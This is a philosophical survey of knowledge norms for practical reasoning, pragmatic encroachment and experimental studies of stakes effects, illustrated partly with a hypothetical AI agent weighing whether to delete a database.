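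This is a problem for the claim that one should maximise expected utility using epistemic probabilities. It is less of a problem for the norm about premises, since the rescuers know that blocking neither shaft will save nine people and can reason from that. An AI agent with thousands of files could be in a similar position, with records containing facts that determine a probability it has not calculated.

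Schwarz thinks that Mary may not know even a rough probability. If the man she saw only looks like Ted, she doesn't know that Ted is there, but turning left still seems right. A defender could say that she acts on a more modest fact, such as that it looks as if Ted is there. Schwarz replies that this makes the norm uninteresting, because her evidence alone then explains why turning left is right. She also can't work out where Fred is likely to be just from how things look, since she needs background assumptions too. In a comment on Schwarz's post, Stanley falls back on the reply that such people have an excuse.

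Hawthorne and Stanley extend the same excuse to someone with a credence of 0.4 in rain who grabs an umbrella and rushes out before they can find out how likely rain is. But as with Brown's train passenger, taking the umbrella seems sensible, not merely excusable. Williamson argues that urgency can override the knowledge norm for assertion, because more general norms of action sometimes require people to say what they don't know. Hawthorne and Stanley cannot use that argument, because their norm already applies to action in general.

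Schiffer also objects that Jane might be justified in taking the umbrella even if she had no concept of epistemic probability. Animals and small children may lack the concept and still act sensibly under uncertainty. Hawthorne and Stanley answer that animals and children can act on the underlying facts. For example, a child could turn left because most people pointed that way. Hawthorne and Stanley also think the concept of chance is quite basic, since people who have never studied probability understand "it's likely to rain".

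But the child also knows that two people pointed right, and this answer doesn't explain why the three who pointed left get more weight. If the child has no thoughts about likelihood, the obvious candidate is a credence.

### Why knowledge might have probability 1

Hawthorne and Stanley also claim that whatever an agent knows has probability 1 for that agent. This follows from defining epistemic probability as probability given K, everything the agent knows. If p is part of K, then P(p | K) is 1.

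The agent may still feel some doubt about something it knows. Suppose someone knows that they turned off the coffee pot but becomes anxious after leaving home. Because they know the pot is off, the probability that it is off is 1 for them, even if their credence is lower. Hawthorne and Stanley say that this person shouldn't treat the anxiety as a reason to go back, but would have an excuse for doing so.

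Part of their argument for the claim concerns combining pieces of knowledge. On Fantl and McGrath's approach, someone can know p when its probability is less than 1, so long as assuming p would not change which option they should prefer. Hawthorne and Stanley object with a case about fines. Suppose an action risks a £10 fine under each of two laws. You are 90% confident that each law is in force and 80% confident that both are. They leave the benefit of the action open, but £19.50 will do:

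- The expected fines are £18, so you should act.
- If you assume that one particular law is in force, the other has a probability of 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. The expected fines are then about £18.89, and you should still act.
- If you assume that both are in force, the fines come to £20, and you should not act.

On Fantl and McGrath's approach, you could therefore know that each law is in force, and deduce that both are, without knowing that both are. Hawthorne and Stanley want to keep the principle that people can gain knowledge by deducing things from what they already know. If known propositions all have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and the problem does not arise. Hawthorne and Stanley acknowledge that many epistemologists would rather give up the principle.

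### Betting at any odds

If known propositions have probability 1, it seems that one should bet on them at any odds. To see why, take the earlier example, in which deleting a test copy is worth 1, and let L stand for the loss from deleting live orders. If P is the probability that the database is a test copy, the expected value of deleting it is:

P × 1 − (1 − P) × L

This is positive only if P is greater than L / (1 + L), which gives these action thresholds:

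| Possible loss (L) | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.968 |
| 100 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 |

If the agent knows that the database is a test copy, P is 1 and deletion has an expected value of 1 however large L is. Similarly, if you know what you had for breakfast, you should apparently stake your life on it to win a cent, a bet most people would refuse. The objection is that we must therefore deny either that people know ordinary facts or that knowledge has probability 1.

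Hawthorne and Stanley point out that other decision theories face similar problems. If rational action depends on credences, someone who is certain that they feel cold should accept a contract that pays them a cent if they feel cold and kills ten children if they don't. This is a fair point, but the problem is harder for Hawthorne and Stanley to avoid. A defender of the credence view can say that people should almost never be completely certain of ordinary facts, while Hawthorne and Stanley cannot say that people almost never know such facts.

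One of their replies is that knowledge may depend on the stakes. An agent might know that a database is a test copy when little depends on it, but not when an error would be catastrophic. The probability would then drop below 1, and the agent would no longer have to take the risk. They recognise that this doesn't help when the odds are extreme but the stakes are low. Suppose you can win a million-millionth of a penny if you are right and lose three dollars if you are wrong. Three dollars is probably too little to stop you from knowing, so this reply alone would imply that you should take the bet.

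Hawthorne and Stanley's other reply distinguishes a right act from the bad disposition behind it. Someone who takes an enormous risk on something they know may be acting and reasoning as they should. But the same person would probably take the same risk in a similar case where they only seemed to know, with disastrous results. We can criticise this disposition without criticising the bet. The distinction seems useful for AI agents, since a company might run the same agent on thousands of databases and would care how it behaved across all of them. But Hawthorne and Stanley would still have to say that the bet itself was right, which is implausible.

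Schwarz gives a case in which acting on knowledge means turning down a bet. For one cent, Ted can buy a bet that pays infinite happiness if the Anarchist Pogo Party of Germany wins the next federal election, and his credence that it will win is 0.0001. In some contexts, we would say that Ted knows the party will not win, and if so he can reason that the bet will lose him a cent. Yet refusing seems irrational. Stanley replies that Ted should buy the bet, and that the case challenges only the claim that knowledge is sufficient for acting on a proposition, not the claim that it is necessary.

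### Three ways to combine knowledge with decision theory

Weatherson (2012) argues in *Knowledge, Bets and Interests* that knowledge determines what goes into a decision problem. A decision table usually has a row for each option and a column for each possible state of the world. Every table leaves out countless possibilities, such as a vengeful god who will punish anyone who chooses a particular option. On Weatherson's view, one may leave out a state if and only if the decision maker knows it is not actual, and one may write an outcome into the table if and only if the decision maker knows it is correct.

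Weatherson gives the example of Alice, who is at a roulette table with a $1,000 chip and is considering a bet on 28. We could describe her options as "bet and win $1,000" or "don't bet and win nothing". This description is accurate, because 28 is about to come up, but very misleading, because her chance of winning is only 1 in 38. He thinks the problem is that Alice doesn't know that betting will win her $1,000.

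A rival rule would let people treat a proposition as certain whenever doing so doesn't change which option is best. Weatherson objects with the case of Luc, who has $1,000 and can bet $10 for a 1 in 38 chance of winning $400. Luc's utility is the square root of his wealth, so winning would raise it by about 5.79 and losing would lower it by about 0.16. Weighted by probability, the bet is very slightly bad for him, so he should decline it, as he should if he were certain to lose. But a decision table that left out the possibility of winning wouldn't show how close the decision is. If he could bet $1 to win $40 at the same odds, he should accept.

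Weatherson also rejects a requirement of absolute certainty, because people are certain of so little that decision theory would hardly ever apply. He admits that it is hard to find a clear counterexample to requiring only justified true belief, and he prefers knowledge mainly because it seems a more natural relation.

Weatherson's rule raises the problem of extreme odds again. Suppose Barry hears a familiar musician playing outside and knows that it is Beth. A genie offers him $10 if it is Beth and a thousand years of torture if it isn't. If Barry still knows that it is Beth, he may leave the torture outcome out of his decision table, and then accepting is plainly better. Weatherson thinks that Barry should obviously refuse, and concludes that Barry no longer knows that it is Beth once he gets the offer. In *Against Weatherson on How to Frame a Decision Problem* (2016), Blackson rejects the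 rule, arguing that some rational decisions require us to keep states in the table that we know do not obtain. In the chapter *Knowledge* (2024), Weatherson continues to defend the idea behind the rule, arguing that people can take what they know as given in every inquiry about what to do.

Sarah Moss proposes instead that credences can themselves be knowledge. On this view, Jane's credence of 0.4 in rain can be knowledge even if she has no belief about how probable rain is given her evidence. The content of her knowledge is a set of probability spaces rather than an ordinary proposition. A probability space is, roughly, a way of assigning probabilities to possibilities, and the set contains those that give rain a probability of 0.4. Jane can then rely directly on her credence without breaking a knowledge norm. However, knowledge is supposed to require truth, and it is unclear what would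 make this kind of content true. For example, a dry afternoon would not show that Jane's credence was false.

In *Knowledge in Action*, Weisberg (2013) argues that knowledge and credences can both have a role in practical reasoning. Some credences amount to beliefs about chances, and these can be knowledge. In other cases, the agent reasons from a known possibility, and the credence determines how much weight to give it. If two people both know that it may rain, the one with a credence of 0.4 might take an umbrella while the one with a credence of 0.1 does not. This would explain how a child with no concept of chance could give more weight to the three people who pointed left. But it also means that a state other than knowledge helps determine what to do.

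These proposals describe the driver at the fork differently. For Weatherson, the driver has to include both possible locations in the decision table, because they don't know that either is wrong. For Moss, the driver can know something by having the right credence that the restaurant is on the left. For Weisberg, the driver might know only that the restaurant may be on either side, and give more weight to the left. All three can agree that the driver should turn left.

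### What is left of the norm

If known probabilities can be reasons, people can usually justify the option with the highest expected value without breaking the norm. Fassio and Gao describe Naoko, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $4,000 prize. Someone offers her 50 cents for it. The ticket is worth 40 cents on average, so selling has the higher expected value. Fassio and Gao say that selling still seems unreasonable, and that the knowledge norm explains this because she doesn't know her ticket will lose. But on Hawthorne and Stanley's view, Naoko may sell because 50 cents is more than the ticket's expected value. As with the ticket sold for five dollars, the norm only prevents her from using the premise that the ticket will lose.

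The norm also doesn't settle some questions that affect expected value, such as how much Naoko should want the prize or whether she should avoid risk. It restricts the information she may use, which can make a difference if we calculate expected values from what people know instead of from their credences. Fassio and Gao cite Daniel Greco's example of someone who is convinced that Martians are plotting against them and buys large amounts of tin foil for protective hats. Buying the foil may maximise expected utility given their credences, but nothing they know makes the plot likely. However, a requirement that credences be rational would also count against the purchase, without mentioning knowledge.

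Knowledge makes more of a difference when two beliefs seem equally good. In another of Fassio and Gao's cases, you remember seeing one chocolate bar in the kitchen and another in the living room. Getting a bar is worth 101, and the slightly longer walk to the kitchen subtracts 1. Unknown to you, your partner has eaten the bar in the living room. You know there is a bar in the kitchen, so that has probability 1. You don't know there is one in the living room, although it is 99% likely given what you do know. Going to the kitchen has an expected value of 100, compared with 99.99 for the living room. But you have no way of noticing this difference, and from your point of view it makes sense to go to the nearer room.

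This suggests someone trying to follow the norm would usually make the same choices as someone maximising expected value with well-supported credences. Moss responds that a theory based on knowledge can still help us assess other people's decisions and our own past ones, even when it could not have guided them. Fassio and Gao doubt this, because people looking back usually judge a choice by all the facts they have since learned rather than by what the person knew at the time.

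Blame may be an exception to this general agreement. Fassio and Gao discuss Lara Buchak's example of a phone stolen from a room where only Jake and Barbara were present. You know that men are ten times more likely to steal phones than women. You might reasonably bet that Jake took it, but it seems wrong to blame him on this basis, even if the probability were 99%. If this is right, some responses require knowledge of the fact itself, not just of its probability.

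For AI agents, the norm could also matter when one decision leads to another. None of these authors discusses such a case, but we can extend the database example. Suppose the agent knows only that the database is 98% likely to be a test copy. Because there is a backup, the possible loss is 30, and deleting the database has an expected value of 0.38. The agent deletes it and later considers deleting the backup. This would also be worth 1 if the data were useless, but the possible loss would now be 100. If the agent recorded "98% likely to be a test copy", it can repeat the calculation, get an expected value of −1.02, and keep the backup. If it recorded "this was a test copy", it has no reason to keep the backup and deletes that too.

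## The argument that higher stakes make knowledge harder to have

Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon. They want to deposit their paychecks, but the queues at the bank are long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday morning two weeks ago. In the low-stakes version, they have no bills to pay soon, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, so they can come back then. In the high-stakes version, a bill is coming due, their account is almost empty, and they have to deposit the money by Saturday. Sarah points out that banks do change their hours, and Hannah admits she doesn't know the bank will be open.

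Hannah seems to be right both times, although her evidence is the same. The difference is in the stakes, or how much she would lose by acting on a false proposition. Some philosophers therefore defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that practical facts such as stakes help determine whether someone knows a proposition. Their opponents defend purism, the view that whether someone knows a proposition depends only on truth-related factors, such as evidence and reliability.

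Stanley published these bank cases in 2005, adapting a pair by Keith DeRose. They are imperfect evidence because Hannah's own words may sway the reader, and because she may simply have lost confidence in the high-stakes version. *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021) avoids both problems with a Hannah who makes no claim about knowledge, believes in both versions that the bank will be open, and drives home. In the risky version, she could lose her house if she can't pay her mortgage by Sunday. Philosophers disagree about whether this Hannah knows the bank will be open, and researchers have also asked the public about such cases.

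### From knowledge to action

The main argument for encroachment tries not to rely on reactions to cases about knowledge alone:

1. If you know that p, you may act on p.
2. When the stakes are high, Hannah may not act on the proposition that the bank will be open on Saturday. She should join the queue, or go in and ask.
3. So when the stakes are high, she does not know that the bank will be open.
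4. When the stakes are low, she does know it, on the same evidence.
5. So what someone knows depends partly on the stakes.

Fantl and McGrath gave an early version of this argument in *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification* (2002) and developed it in *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* (2009). Hawthorne and Stanley defended similar conclusions in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004) and *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), respectively. According to Schroeder's *Stakes, withholding, and the subject-sensitivity of ‘knows’* (2008), Hawthorne relied on lotteries, Stanley on cases, and Fantl and McGrath on the fallibility of knowledge.

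Under Premise 1, knowing a proposition is sufficient for acting on it. The argument does not depend on knowledge also being necessary, so Jason's stolen milk and the hacked train timetable do not count against it.

Fantl and McGrath support premise 1 by appealing to how people extend their knowledge through deduction. Suppose you know that the train at the platform stops in Foxboro, and that if it does, boarding is the best thing you can do in light of all your goals. You can then deduce, and so come to know, that boarding is the best thing to do. And if you know that, it is rational to board. It seems incoherent to say that you know p, and that A is the thing to do if p, but that you had better do B.

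Suppose your career depends on reaching Foxboro, and your only evidence that the train stops there is that you overheard a stranger say so. It would be rational to check before boarding, so by this reasoning you don't know that it stops there. If you were going to Providence on holiday and hardly cared whether the train stopped in Foxboro, the stranger's remark could be enough for you to know that it does.

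Fantl and McGrath turn this into a general condition. You know p only if your options actually rank in the same order as they would assuming p is true. When your career is at risk, boarding is better than checking if we assume the train stops in Foxboro, because checking is a minor inconvenience. But checking is actually better than boarding, so you fail the condition.

They apply the same condition to justification, by which they mean having evidence good enough for knowledge. What it is rational for you to prefer depends on your evidence and your basic preferences. So if someone who knows that the train stops in Foxboro may board, so may someone who has the same evidence and preferences but lacks knowledge for a reason other than insufficient evidence. A person therefore needs more evidence when the stakes are higher.

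Not every practical consideration has this effect. Suppose someone threatens to hurt you if you believe that George W. Bush is president. You would rather not believe it, but you would have the same preference on the assumption that Bush is president, so the threat doesn't stop you from knowing that he is. If someone offers you a large reward for double-checking that today is Tuesday, you should check regardless of what day it is, so the reward doesn't stop you from knowing that it is Tuesday.

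### The action threshold

When deleting a test copy was worth 1, the action threshold was L / (1 + L). The formula extends to any gain. Suppose acting gains b if p is true and loses L if p is false, while holding back is worth 0. If Pr(p) is the probability of p, the expected value of acting is Pr(p) × b − (1 − Pr(p)) × L, so one should act only if:

Pr(p) > L / (L + b)

None of these philosophers discusses the agent deciding whether to delete a database, but we can apply the formula to its decision. Suppose that, given an inventory with a good track record, the probability that the database is a test copy is 0.98, and that deleting a test copy is worth 1.

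| Loss if the database is live (L) | Action threshold | Expected value of deleting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.98 − 0.18 = 0.80 | Delete |
| 99 | 99/100 = 0.99 | 0.98 − 1.98 = −1.00 | Hold back |

If the database is a test copy, deleting it is better in both rows. When the loss is 9, deleting it also has the higher expected value given the agent's uncertainty, so the agent meets Fantl and McGrath's condition and may know that the database is a test copy. When the loss is 99, the agent fails the condition and does not know this. The result changes at a loss of 49, where the expected gain and the expected loss are both 0.98.

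Meeting the condition is not enough for knowledge. An agent whose only evidence is that 98 of 100 identical-looking databases are test copies would also meet it when the loss is 9. But that agent does not seem to know that this database is a test copy, just as a lottery player does not know that a ticket will lose.

A purist could accept premise 1 and set a fixed standard of evidence high enough for any decision. However, for any probability below 1, some possible loss is large enough to raise the threshold above that probability. Fantl and McGrath argue that such a standard would rule out much ordinary knowledge. You may know from memory that your car is in the driveway, but if lives depended on its being there and you had time to look, you ought to look. A purist who accepts premise 1 therefore seems forced towards scepticism.

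On Fantl and McGrath's view, the probability can stay at 0.98 while the threshold rises above it. Hawthorne and Stanley give known propositions a probability of 1, so they would have to say that the probability falls when the larger loss removes the agent's knowledge.

### Stakes and odds

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to b. It is 0.90 when the possible loss is 9 and the possible gain is 1, and it is still 0.90 when the loss is 900 and the gain is 100. This fits the view Weatherson defends in *Knowledge*, that people lose knowledge when they face long odds, not high stakes as such.

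Weatherson's main example, in *Interests* (2024), is a game with only $50 at stake. The player, Anisa, chooses a red or a blue sentence, says whether it is true, and wins the money if she is right. The red sentence is "Two plus two equals four". The blue one is "The Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415", which Anisa read last night in a reliable history book. She chooses the blue sentence, says that it is true, and wins. Weatherson thinks her choice was irrational because she took a needless risk. He concludes that she knew the date last night but does not know it while playing.

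The formula gives the same result. Choosing blue over red gains nothing if the book is right and loses $50 if it is wrong, so b is 0 and the threshold is 1. An agent considering deleting a database would be in Anisa's position if it could free the same amount of storage by clearing an empty disk instead. On Weatherson's view, the agent might then not know that the database is a test copy, even if deleting live data would do little harm.

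High stakes can also make no difference. In one of Schroeder's cases, Hannah and Sarah remember on a Saturday morning that only one of their bank's two branches is open until noon, and they have time to try just one. Hannah says she knows which one is open, because she went to the Chapala Street branch two weeks ago and it was open. Schroeder thinks she is equally right to say this whether or not they have a bill to pay. If going to the wrong branch would be equally bad whichever branch that is, Hannah should go to Chapala Street as long as it is more than 50% likely to be the open one, however high the stakes are.

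In Schroeder's explanation, the harm of a false belief gives us reason to withhold judgment, and the harm of having no belief gives us reason to make up our minds. Having a bill to pay usually increases only the harm of wrongly believing that the bank will be open. When Hannah has to choose a branch at once, it also increases the harm of having no belief. By contrast, two engineers choosing an alloy for a space shuttle can wait for more research, so the danger to astronauts makes it harder for them to know that the alloy is suitable.

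### Knowing and still needing to check

Brown challenges premise 1 with a case about a surgeon. A student watches the surgeon examine a patient whose left kidney is diseased. Later, when the patient is anaesthetised in the operating theatre, the surgeon stops to read the patient's notes. The student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible. If the nurse is right, the surgeon knows that the left kidney is diseased but shouldn't yet act on that knowledge.

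In another of Brown's cases, a lecturer tells a student that she has passed her exams. The lecturer knows this from the examiners' meeting that morning, but a colleague complains that the lecturer should have had the pass list in front of her. When the lecturer protests that she knew, the colleague says that isn't the point.

Brown explains these cases by pointing out that two people can know the same thing while one is in a better position to rely on it. Suppose two people know that a film starts at seven, but one has only read the listings and the other has also phoned the cinema. Some decisions might require the second person's stronger position.

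Fantl and McGrath could answer that the surgeon does not know which kidney is diseased, given how much harm a mistake would do. Brown objects that this assumes pragmatic encroachment, which premise 1 was supposed to help establish. But the argument from deduction supports premise 1 without assuming encroachment. The surgeon seems to know that if the left kidney is diseased, removing it now is better than taking time to check the notes. If she also knows that it is diseased, it seems she can deduce that she should remove it now. Someone who accepts the nurse's verdict has to say where this argument goes wrong.

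If the hospital required surgeons to check, reading the notes would be best even on the assumption that the left kidney is diseased, just as checking that it is Tuesday is best when there is a reward for checking. The case would then not threaten premise 1. But the nurse mentions the danger of a mistake, not a requirement to check.

Hawthorne and Stanley's distinction between a right act and a bad disposition suggests another answer. Perhaps the surgeon may operate at once, and we object only because a surgeon willing to do so would eventually remove a healthy kidney. Brown replies that if such mistakes could easily happen, the surgeon probably doesn't know which kidney is diseased. If such mistakes are very unlikely, the disposition may be no worse than a willingness to cross roads that look clear.

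Jennifer Lackey gives a different kind of counterexample, about assertion. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an oncologist returns from a day off just before seeing a patient. A colleague from the lab has time to tell her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. The oncologist now knows the diagnosis, but only second-hand, and she knows nothing else about the test results. Lackey thinks the oncologist should not yet tell the patient. If Lackey is right, knowing something is not always enough to make it appropriate to assert, at least for an expert speaking as an expert.

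To make this an objection to premise 1, we would need a similar case about action. For example, one AI agent might tell another that a database is a test copy without giving grounds. Even if the second agent thereby knew this, one could argue that it should not delete the database, because it could not explain the decision to anyone. But an oncologist plausibly has a duty to explain herself to her patients, and the agent's fault may likewise lie in failing such a duty rather than in relying on p. This case is therefore weaker evidence against premise 1 than the surgeon case.

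A more general reply to both kinds of case is that a knowledge norm specifies what may serve as a reason, but not which reasons are sufficient for which actions. The surgeon may treat the fact that the left kidney is diseased as a reason to remove it, but the norm does not determine whether this reason is sufficient for cutting before reading the notes.

This reply protects the norm but weakens the argument for encroachment. If knowing p only allows someone to treat p as a reason, Hannah could know that the bank will be open, treat this as a reason to drive home, and still have to queue. We could no longer infer that she doesn't know from the fact that she has to queue. To close this gap, Fantl and McGrath later use a stronger principle: if you know p, then p is warranted enough to justify you in doing anything. Other considerations might still count against an action, but the chance that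 p is false could not. The nurse cites that chance, so the surgeon case directly challenges this principle.

Hughes (2015), in *Essays on the Nature and Roles of Knowledge*, tries to avoid such counterexamples by starting from a claim about some cases rather than a universal principle, since encroachment requires only that stakes sometimes affect knowledge. Hughes argues that purists who think we can know things without being certain must either say that we are badly mistaken about how much warrant is enough to set aside a possible error when we act, or reject central principles of decision theory.

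### Other explanations of the bank cases

Contextualists, including DeRose, think that the standard for "knowing" something varies with the speaker's situation, much as the standard for being "tall" does. When Hannah has no bills, her statement "I know" is true. When she has a bill to pay, the standard is higher, and "I don't know" is true. On this view, stakes affect what the word "know" expresses, so the two statements can both be true without Hannah gaining or losing knowledge.

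Fantl and McGrath reply that a contextualist who accepts premise 1 and rejects encroachment must say that the meaning of "rational to prefer" varies with the speaker. But it seems rational for the traveller whose career is at risk to check before boarding, no matter who is speaking. There is also no obvious standard that could vary, because preferring one option to another only requires ranking it higher. This reply does not work against a contextualist who rejects premise 1.

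Contextualism more easily explains cases in which the speaker has more at stake than the person being discussed. Suppose Sarah has a bill to pay and is discussing a colleague who has none and whose only evidence is a visit to the bank two weeks ago. It may seem wrong for Sarah to say that the colleague knows the bank will be open. A contextualist can say that Sarah's own standard is high, whereas on Stanley's view the relevant stakes are the colleague's, which are low. Stanley responds that Sarah shouldn't let her own situation affect her judgment of what it is rational for someone else to do. Brown notes that this response depends on the link between knowledge and practical reasoning that her counterexamples put in doubt.

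Purists usually say that Hannah's knowledge is the same in both versions, and that we mistake some other difference for a difference in knowledge. Brown suggests that if Hannah said "I know" when a bill was due, she would convey that she could rule out even a recent change in the bank's hours. She can't, so the remark would be misleading even if it were true. Richard Foley distinguishes rational belief, which depends only on the goal of accuracy, from responsible belief, which also depends on a person's other goals. In the high-stakes version, Hannah's belief could be rational but not responsible.

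Leary's related explanation is that the danger of losing the house is a practical reason against believing that the bank will be open, but does not affect whether Hannah's evidence is good enough for knowledge. She supports this by comparing belief with attitudes such as admiration and fear. Admiring your boss or being unafraid of a bear can be risky in the same way as Hannah's belief, but this does not make your boss less admirable or the bear more dangerous. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that a risky belief must lack support, but on its own it does not show what is wrong with Fantl and McGrath's argument from deduction.

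High stakes might also remove knowledge by removing belief. *Evidentialism and Pragmatic Constraints on Outright Belief* argues that outright belief requires enough confidence to be willing to act. An agent with a credence of 0.98 might therefore believe that a database is a test copy when the possible loss is 9, but not when it is 99. Purists can accept this, since they agree that knowledge requires belief. Nagel, in *Knowledge Ascriptions and the Psychological Consequences of Changing Stakes*, points out that the desire for a settled answer, called the need for closure, affects both whether people have a settled belief and how accurately they think. We therefore can't assume that Hannah's state of mind is the same in both versions. Golovko (2025), in *Weatherson’s Example, Pragmatic Encoachment, and Epistemic Basing Relation*, argues that Fantl and McGrath neglect the role of degrees of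 confidence, and so fail to refute the view that justification depends only on evidence.

Brown doubts that high stakes always undermine belief, and thinks we can stipulate that someone like the surgeon still believes. If that is right, purists need a different explanation for those cases.

Purists also face an objection about what people can sensibly say. Weatherson imagines a bet that gives a baby a second of joy if the Battle of Agincourt took place in 1415 and condemns all of humanity to eternal torment if it didn't. Suppose Chamari, who has read the same book as Anisa, declines. Most purists would say that she is rational and still knows the date. But to explain why she declined, she would have to say that the battle took place in 1415 but might not have, which sounds absurd. A purist could reply that she knows the date but should not assert it when the stakes are so high. Weatherson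 answers that if the standard for assertion varies with people's interests, we would need a very good reason not to identify that standard with knowledge.

### Someone unaware of the stakes

In another of Stanley's cases, Hannah and Sarah have a bill coming due and almost nothing in their account, but do not know either fact. Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow. On Stanley's view she does not know this, because she has a lot at stake whether or not she realises it. This is a problem for the explanation that high stakes remove knowledge by removing belief, since Hannah is as confident as she would be with no bill to pay.

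Schroeder agrees that she doesn't know, although he thinks her belief is rational. He compares her with someone who fails to notice a sign saying that the bank will be closed, or who relies on a newspaper without realising that its editor fills it with lies. These people also believe rationally, but facts they are unaware of prevent them from knowing. A weakness of the comparison is that an unpaid bill, unlike the sign or the editor's lies, has no bearing on whether the bank will be open or whether the evidence can be trusted.

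Fantl and McGrath's condition seems to give a different result, because it depends on what a person's evidence makes it rational to prefer. Given what Hannah is aware of, she should prefer to drive home, and she would also prefer this if she assumed that the bank would be open. She therefore meets the condition and may know that the bank will be open.

The two views can differ about a database agent that has good evidence of a working backup but doesn't know that the backup failed last night, making the possible loss 99 instead of 9. On Stanley's view, if the company's losses count as the agent's stakes, the agent no longer knows that the database is a test copy. It would violate the knowledge norm by relying on that premise, but would have an excuse. On Fantl and McGrath's view, the agent may still know that the database is a test copy, and its mistake is about the backup.

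### Knowledge that comes and goes

If stakes affect knowledge, someone can gain or lose knowledge of a fact with no change in their evidence for it. Suppose the company's backup works on Monday, fails on Tuesday, and works again on Wednesday, and the agent hears about each change. The agent could know on Monday that the database is a test copy, not know it on Tuesday, and know it again on Wednesday, without learning anything new about the database. Many philosophers find this implausible.

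Weatherson accepts that knowledge can come and go in this way. In *Changes* (Weatherson 2024), he replies that the objection confuses the claim that a backup doesn't make an agent know something about a database with the claim that the agent would still know it if the backup failed. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. He also argues that objections of this kind would count against any theory on which knowledge is more than rational true belief. Other facts outside a person's awareness can affect knowledge too. For example, whether an agent knows that a database is a test copy can depend on whether engineers have recently moved live orders in and out of it. But those moves, unlike a backup, affect how easily the agent could have been wrong, so a purist can object on that ground without objecting to every theory of knowledge.

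Encroachment has nevertheless gained support. Weatherson says that for years philosophers discussed it widely but almost nobody endorsed it, and that more positive discussions have appeared since 2020. Friedman explains in *how do interests matter?* that his own recent version extends it to belief and evidence, and counts theoretical interests as well as practical ones. This complicates the bank cases, because if evidence also depends on interests, we cannot assume that Hannah has the same evidence in both versions. We would have to say instead that she has had the same experiences and has the same memories.

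Another difficulty is the problem of the two fines, in which someone could apparently know that each of two laws is in force without being able to know by deduction that both are. Fantl and McGrath may have a reply, because their condition covers preferences between states of affairs, not just between available actions. Call the laws x and y. With the benefit set at £19.50, you prefer acting with y in force to not acting with y in force, since the expected fines are about £18.89. On the assumption that x is also in force, the fines are £20 and your preference reverses. You therefore fail the condition for x, and by the same reasoning for y. This means you don't know that either law is in force, so deduction doesn't fail. But your knowledge would then depend on a comparison you don't have to make, since you aren't choosing between actions with y already settled. Fantl and McGrath also restrict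 which comparisons count, and it is unclear whether this one would.

Hawthorne and Stanley also complain that Fantl and McGrath get the order of explanation backwards. On Fantl and McGrath's account, Hannah doesn't know that the bank will be open because it would be irrational for her to wait until Saturday. Hawthorne and Stanley think waiting would be irrational because she doesn't know. This does seem to be how people ordinarily criticise such decisions.

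However, if Hannah shouldn't wait because she lacks knowledge, we still need to explain how the bill stopped her from knowing. Fantl and McGrath can say that it made waiting irrational, but Hawthorne and Stanley cannot say this without reasoning in a circle. Leary describes three ways stakes might affect knowledge. Higher stakes might raise the support a belief needs, give someone another reason to withhold judgment, or weaken the reasons for the belief. Hawthorne and Stanley could adopt one of these accounts, but they would have to explain why the bill has that effect without appealing to what it is rational for Hannah to do.

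The order of explanation also affects how useful the norm would be to an AI agent, although none of these authors discusses this. If Fantl and McGrath are right, an agent facing a possible loss of 99 would have to work out whether to delete the database before it could tell whether it knows that the database is a test copy, so asking "do I know this?" would not help it decide. If Hawthorne and Stanley are right, the answer could help it decide, but the agent would need some other way to tell how much evidence knowledge requires when the possible loss is that large.

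## Experiments on whether people's knowledge judgments follow the stakes

The case for pragmatic encroachment rests partly on the prediction that ordinary speakers will agree that Hannah knows the bank will be open when little depends on it, but deny that she knows when a bill is due. Stanley offered no survey evidence for this prediction. Contextualists need it too. *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) quotes DeRose's view that the best grounds for contextualism come from how people use "know" in ordinary talk. Experimenters have been testing the prediction since about 2010, and their results depend heavily on how they ask the question.

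### Keeping the evidence fixed

In an evidence-fixed design, researchers give people either a low-stakes or a high-stakes story, with the same evidence in both, and ask whether the character knows. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen 2019) cites early studies by Buckwalter and by Feltz and Zarpentine that found no effect of stakes. Another early experiment gave 241 students in California a story about a bank's hours. Higher stakes made them agree less strongly that a character named Hannah knew, but on average they still agreed. Even when the stakes were high and a second character pointed out that banks change their hours, only 28% denied that Hannah knew.

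Rose, Machery and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, reported in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*. They collected answers from 4,504 people at 19 sites in 15 countries. Each person read one of two versions of a story about Bob, who was at the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago and tells his wife he knows it will be open tomorrow. In one version, the deposit isn't urgent. In the other, the bank will refuse a large and important cheque unless the money is in the account by Monday morning.

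The researchers excluded everyone who misjudged how important the deposit was, which left 3,530 people. Of these, 85% agreed that Bob's claim to know was true when the stakes were low, and 82% when they were high. With so many people, even a three-point gap is statistically significant, but it is tiny. Its Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.051, about half the 0.1 that conventionally counts as a small effect.

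People sometimes say that a character "knows" something because they are imagining that character's point of view. Rose and colleagues therefore also asked whether Bob knew or only thought he knew. Fewer people chose knowledge on this stricter question, but the stakes still made little difference (63% against 58%). The stakes had a small effect on the original question in Spain, the UK and Japan, and on the stricter question in Germany and the United States, but no site showed an effect on both.

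Because the stakes in bank stories might be too low to affect people's judgments, Francis and colleagues wrote six stories with four levels of stakes each, and 97 people rated their agreement with claims about knowledge. In one story, Elaine, a medical researcher, correctly follows a checklist for making a vaccine. At the lowest level, a mistake would give one volunteer mild cold-like symptoms. At the highest, it would kill 100 volunteers after days of excruciating pain. The ratings hardly changed between levels in any of the stories. However, people agreed quite strongly at every level that the characters knew, so Elaine's evidence may have been too good for the stakes to matter.

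Sripada and Stanley did find an effect in 2012, with stories about a woman who is allergic to pine nuts and may have some in her dinner. As Rose and colleagues point out, the effect was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average answers were close to neutral whatever the stakes. When Francis and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a small effect (0.46 standard deviations) only in the one pair of stories where the original had found none, and no effect in the other two pairs. An effect that appears in different stories each time could easily be due to chance. In both experiments, people rated the character's evidence before saying whether she knew, which may have influenced their answers.

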